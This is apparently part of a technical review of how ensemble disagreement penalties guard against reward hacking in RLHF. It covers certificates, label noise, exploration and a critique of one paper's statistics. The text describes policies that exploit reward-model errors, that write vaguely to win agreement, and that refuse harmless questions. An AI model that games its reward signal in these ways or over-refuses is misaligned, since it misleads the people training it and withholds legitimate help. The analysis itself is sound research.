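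Human labels could provide the independent measure if the labellers compare the right responses and do not share the bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which labellers compare step-by-step answers only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. Adding a constant to the score of every step-by-step answer would not change the predicted preference for any labelled pair, so even perfect labels could not reveal that the reward model wrongly favours one style.

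Exact checkers avoid human bias where a task has verifiable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the combined reward from several evaluator models and checked its answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first but fell with extended training while the combined reward kept rising, so the checker exposed errors that the reward did not. The experiment does not settle whether disagreement between the evaluators would have given a warning, because it compared accuracy with the combined reward.

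A checker is useful only if the responses differ in correctness. When Afrin and Shihab used HumanEval, a set of programming problems, none of their generator's programs passed the tests, so the checker could not rank them.

Researchers often measure the quality of open-ended responses with another reward model, whose own errors distort the result. Suppose it gives q + η, where η is its error. Subtracting this from each member's score leaves c − η + uᵢ, so η looks like part of the shared error. If η is independent of the members' errors, it adds Var(η) to the apparent variance of the mean's error without affecting disagreement.

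A developer can correct for this with two independent measures. If their errors are η₁ and η₂, the apparent errors of the ensemble's mean are c + ū − η₁ and c + ū − η₂. When η₁, η₂ and the ensemble's errors are all uncorrelated, the covariance of these apparent errors is Var(c + ū), the variance the developer wants. In a simulation where the correct value was 0.625, a single measure with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while the two-measure method gave 0.623.

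Real reward models may not satisfy this condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures of the same quality with independent errors should not correlate negatively, so at least one of the models must have been a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

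Afrin and Shihab also used the two-measure method to build a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on how much search can exploit an ensemble's errors. For GSM8K, they combined an exact checker with a reward model and used two answers to each of 80 problems. Comparing answers to the same problem removes the prompt's offset. The median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the guarantee required adding about 0.61 to allow for sampling error. The limits were at least as large as the largest error possible on the scoring scale, so the certificate was valid but uninformative in all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and search size.

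The added amount shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The calculation uses the widest range the measurements could have, and a method that also used their observed spread might need fewer. The certificate covers only selection from a fixed generator, so a developer who trained the policy further would need new evidence about its responses.

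## When the penalty falls on the wrong responses

A disagreement penalty can also fail by lowering the reward of a good response that some ensemble members underrate. Sampling error and prompt offsets cause some of these mistaken penalties. Others arise because the ensemble was trained on few similar responses, or because people disagree about such responses.

### How a better answer loses

Suppose a user asks why a program runs slowly. One response gives the usual advice. Another correctly traces the problem to an obscure setting that hardly appears in the preference data, so the members extrapolate differently:

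| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward, k = 0.5 | Reward, k = 1 | Reward, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual advice | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Obscure setting | 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 1.8, 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 0.19 |

If the means match the true rewards, plain averaging picks the better response. The penalty reverses the choice when k exceeds the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations, here 0.5/0.594, or 0.84. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, fully optimising the mean reward would multiply the policy's odds of giving the correct diagnosis rather than the usual advice by about 150. Fully optimising the penalised reward with k = 1 would multiply those odds by 0.4.

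Lowering k to 0.8 would prevent the penalty from ruling out the correct diagnosis, but by the earlier formula a hack would then need to fool only 39% of the members, so fooling two of five would be enough. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may restrict both good and bad unfamiliar outputs.

Penalising each response separately can also be too pessimistic about the policy as a whole. Suppose one member scores a concise answer 2 and a detailed answer 0, and another does the reverse. A policy that writes each answer half the time averages 1 according to both members, so they agree about the policy. But each answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1, so with k = 1 its penalised reward is 0. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* proves that AdvPO, which takes one worst case for the whole policy, is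 less pessimistic than penalising each response separately.

### When people disagree

Suppose people are evenly split between preferring a blunt reply and a gentle one. With unlimited labels, every ensemble member would learn to score the two equally, but with few labels, chance decides which reply seems better. If each member learned from its own sample of n comparisons, the standard deviation of the estimated gap between the two scores would be about 2/√n, which is 0.5 points for 16 comparisons and 0.2 for 100.

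Most ensembles train every member on the same labels, so much of this chance imbalance becomes an error that the members share, but some still shows up as disagreement between them. Coste and colleagues found that flipping a quarter of the labels made the members disagree more even before reinforcement learning began. But in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that the standard deviation of a five-member ensemble did not track the share of labels they had reversed. Label noise can therefore raise disagreement, but that disagreement does not reliably identify the responses that people dispute.

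Some disagreement that looks like noise reflects differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' disagreements often reflect different perspectives, and that standard reward models still decisively favour one response in such cases. If some ensemble members favour a blunt reply and others a gentle one, both replies lose reward, and a noncommittal reply that nobody much likes can score higher. If all the members favour the same reply, there is no penalty, and the policy learns to serve only the group that prefers it.

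*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* deliberately discounts disputed responses and reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents. That result comes from simple decision tasks and simulated robot control, not from conversation, where some users may want the disputed answer.

### Separating label noise from lack of data

PURM, the probabilistic reward model of Sun and colleagues, gives each response a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. It predicts the preference between two responses by averaging the sigmoid over a Gaussian distribution of reward gaps, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². A larger variance moves the prediction towards 50%, so contradictory labels raise the standard deviations. The penalty uses the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses, rather than s itself.

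With 8-billion-parameter reward models, this uncertainty rose as the share of reversed labels approached 50% and fell beyond it. It was also higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on familiar chat. The ordinary ensemble showed neither pattern. But PURM reports both kinds of uncertainty in a single number, so a developer cannot tell from a high value whether more labels would help. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) states that most methods fail to separate the two kinds cleanly in large language models.

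Another weakness of the overlap is that it can make a response look certain just because it scores far above the others, even if it is a hack. For two distributions with the same standard deviation s and means d points apart, the overlap equals exp(−d²/(8s²)). With s = 1, it falls from 1 when the means are equal to 0.14 when they are four points apart.

PURM nevertheless did best when Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO. A language model judged its responses against GPT-4o's:

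| Reward | Steps to best win rate | Best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Worst-case reward | 896 | 50.3% |
| Variance-penalised reward | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM with penalty | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak, and the variance penalty raised the best win rate by less than a point compared with using the mean alone. These figures are reported without margins of error.

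*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) instead models differences between raters. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability that depends on the rater's characteristics. For a gap of one point, a rater prefers the better response 88% of the time with reliability 2, 62% with reliability 0.5, and 27% with reliability −1. Careless raters then have less influence on the reward. The method also gives a confidence interval for each reward, and a pessimistic form of best-of-n sampling picks the candidate whose interval has the highest lower limit.

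This helps if raters are trying to judge the same quality with different skill. But the model has only one reward function, so if two careful groups want opposite things, it must treat one of them as unreliable or contrary.

### When every candidate is uncertain

On a hard prompt, the members may disagree about every response. If all candidates have the same standard deviation s, each loses ks points. The difference between any two penalised rewards is

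(μ₁ − ks) − (μ₂ − ks) = μ₁ − μ₂

so, as with prompt offsets, their ranking doesn't change, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response as it would with the plain mean. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is also the same. The penalty multiplies every response's weight by exp(−ks/β), and this factor disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. *POETS* relies on the same cancellation.

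In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, the cancellation happens at every step. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting ks from every reward in a group lowers the group mean by ks and leaves the group's standard deviation unchanged, so the constant cancels when the group mean is subtracted. PPO instead subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, so the constant cancels only after that estimate has adjusted.

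If every response to a hard prompt gets the same penalty, the penalty does no harm but gives no protection either, because the policy still learns from the mean scores as if they were reliable. In practice, the responses are rarely equally uncertain, because a vague answer makes few claims for the reward models to disagree about. With k = 1, a real attempt with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 scores 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for a vague answer with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

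Reducing the influence of uncertain rewards is gentler than subtracting a penalty from them. Pan and colleagues use four responses to a request for a brief tip to show how a spurious reward can make training discourage a good response. A wordy response gets a spurious score of 20 and a good one gets 8. The group mean is 9, so their advantages are +1.66 and −0.15, and training discourages the good response. UARM gives uncertain rewards less weight in this calculation. In the simplest version, a developer multiplies each advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. Training then reinforces an unusual response with an above-average score less strongly but never discourages it, whereas a subtracted penalty can push the policy away from it.

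### Seeking agreement instead of quality

With a penalty weight of k = 1, a policy gains as much from reducing the standard deviation by half a point as from raising the mean by half a point. It could reduce the standard deviation by writing in familiar formats, making fewer specific claims or avoiding a position.

The evidence that trained policies avoid good but unusual replies is indirect. The penalty's losses on Eisenstein and colleagues' Helpfulness task are consistent with it rejecting good replies that the reward models disagreed about, but win rates alone cannot show that those replies were unusual. Sun and colleagues found that a penalty coefficient of 50, instead of 10, was too large for the policy to learn a stable strategy.

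Other results suggest the opposite. In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, disagreement still rose slightly under the variance penalty, so the policy's final responses were no less disputed than its initial ones. In two examples from Sun and colleagues, the policy trained on an ordinary reward model refused harmless questions, while the one trained with PURM's penalty answered them. Two selected examples are weak evidence, but they show that excessive caution can also come from hacking an unpenalised reward.

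A more direct test would compare responses with the same mean score from penalised and unpenalised policies. If the penalised policy's responses were less varied and people found them less useful, the policy would probably have learned to produce responses that the reward models agree on.

### Labelling the disputed responses

New labels can show whether a disputed response is good. Under the simplified uncertainty formula for linear reward models with λ = 1, fifteen comparisons between responses that differ by one unit in an unfamiliar feature reduce the uncertainty about that feature from 1 to 0.25 per unit. If the feature is valuable, the ensemble members learn to reward it and most of the penalty disappears.

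Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter policy. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks built on a shared language model predicted the preference for every pair. A simulated rater then labelled the pair for which the predictions varied most. For example, when the task was to classify a comment's sentiment, predictions varied most for "positive" against "Neutral" and least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment."

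With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model and policy continually, which also helped without the ensemble.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also uses disagreement to choose prompts. Each ensemble member votes for the best of 20 responses. Prompts with divided votes go to the labeller, and the ensemble labels a pair for most of the others. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, AERO used 31,500 labels and reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. The strongest competing method reached 14.2% with 45,300 labels. In a separate test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random gave worse results at every label budget, so disagreement helped identify useful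 prompts.

This is more encouraging than the weak link between disagreement and error that Gleave and Irving found, but the result could be different with human raters. AERO's labels came from a reward model and were always consistent. AERO also discards pairs for which the members' average prediction is close to 50%, to avoid using labels on comparisons that people would find ambiguous. Removing this filter made little difference, which is unsurprising with consistent labels.

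### Exploration and pessimism

Choosing disputed responses for labelling is a form of exploration, which means seeking out uncertainty to reduce it. Some methods reward uncertainty directly. For a Gaussian reward, the optimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues adds the variance term that their pessimistic formula subtracts. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with a coefficient that shrank during training. With 5,000 labels from a scripted teacher, adding the standard deviation term raised the success rate from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer and from 80% to 90% at a sweeping task, averaged over five runs.

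In the example of the slow program, adding one standard deviation gives the correct diagnosis 2.16 and the usual advice 1.06, whereas subtracting it ranks the usual advice higher. Adding it encourages exploration, which suits the collection of labels, because overrating a bad response wastes little more than one label and the reward models learn from the mistake. Subtracting it is pessimistic, which suits training between rounds of labelling and choosing responses for users. The reward models are fixed at those stages, so nothing corrects an overrated response, and any training reinforces the mistake.

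Penalising disagreement can conflict with using it to choose what to label when the policy trained on the penalised reward also generates the responses for labelling. That policy produces fewer disputed responses, so labels on its output may never show which disputed responses were good. Developers can avoid this by using disagreement only to choose what to label, as Asghari and colleagues did. They trained their policy on a separate reward estimate with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Developers could add a penalty to that estimate if some of the responses sent for labelling came from a less cautious policy.

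### Does conservative training increase hacking?

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that starting from a more conservative policy can make later reward hacking worse. "Conservatism" here means the strength of the KL-type constraint in direct preference optimisation, not a penalty for disagreement. Sahoo and colleagues trained three policies with constraint coefficients of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. During later online training on school mathematics problems, they compared changes in the ensemble's mean score with changes in the share of correct answers. They measured the ensemble's standard deviation but did not subtract it from the mean.

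Their measure of hacking damage adds up how far the reward model score, relative to its starting value, exceeds accuracy relative to its own starting value. The damage was 31.1 for the least constrained policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most constrained.

These numbers are weak evidence even for the paper's own claim:

- Three results fall into a perfect increasing order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 0.05 cannot be right.
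- The online KL penalty also grew with the constraint coefficient, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier training.
- The gap for the least constrained policy fell as low as about −3 million, and the damage measure counts negative gaps as zero.
- The proposed cause is that a stronger constraint makes the policy's output less varied, but the three policies had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82) before online training. The paper's appendix also derives the opposite relationship between the constraint and entropy from the one in its main text.

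Average disagreement was higher in the runs with more damage. That would be a reason to try penalising disagreement, but three runs are too few to establish a link.
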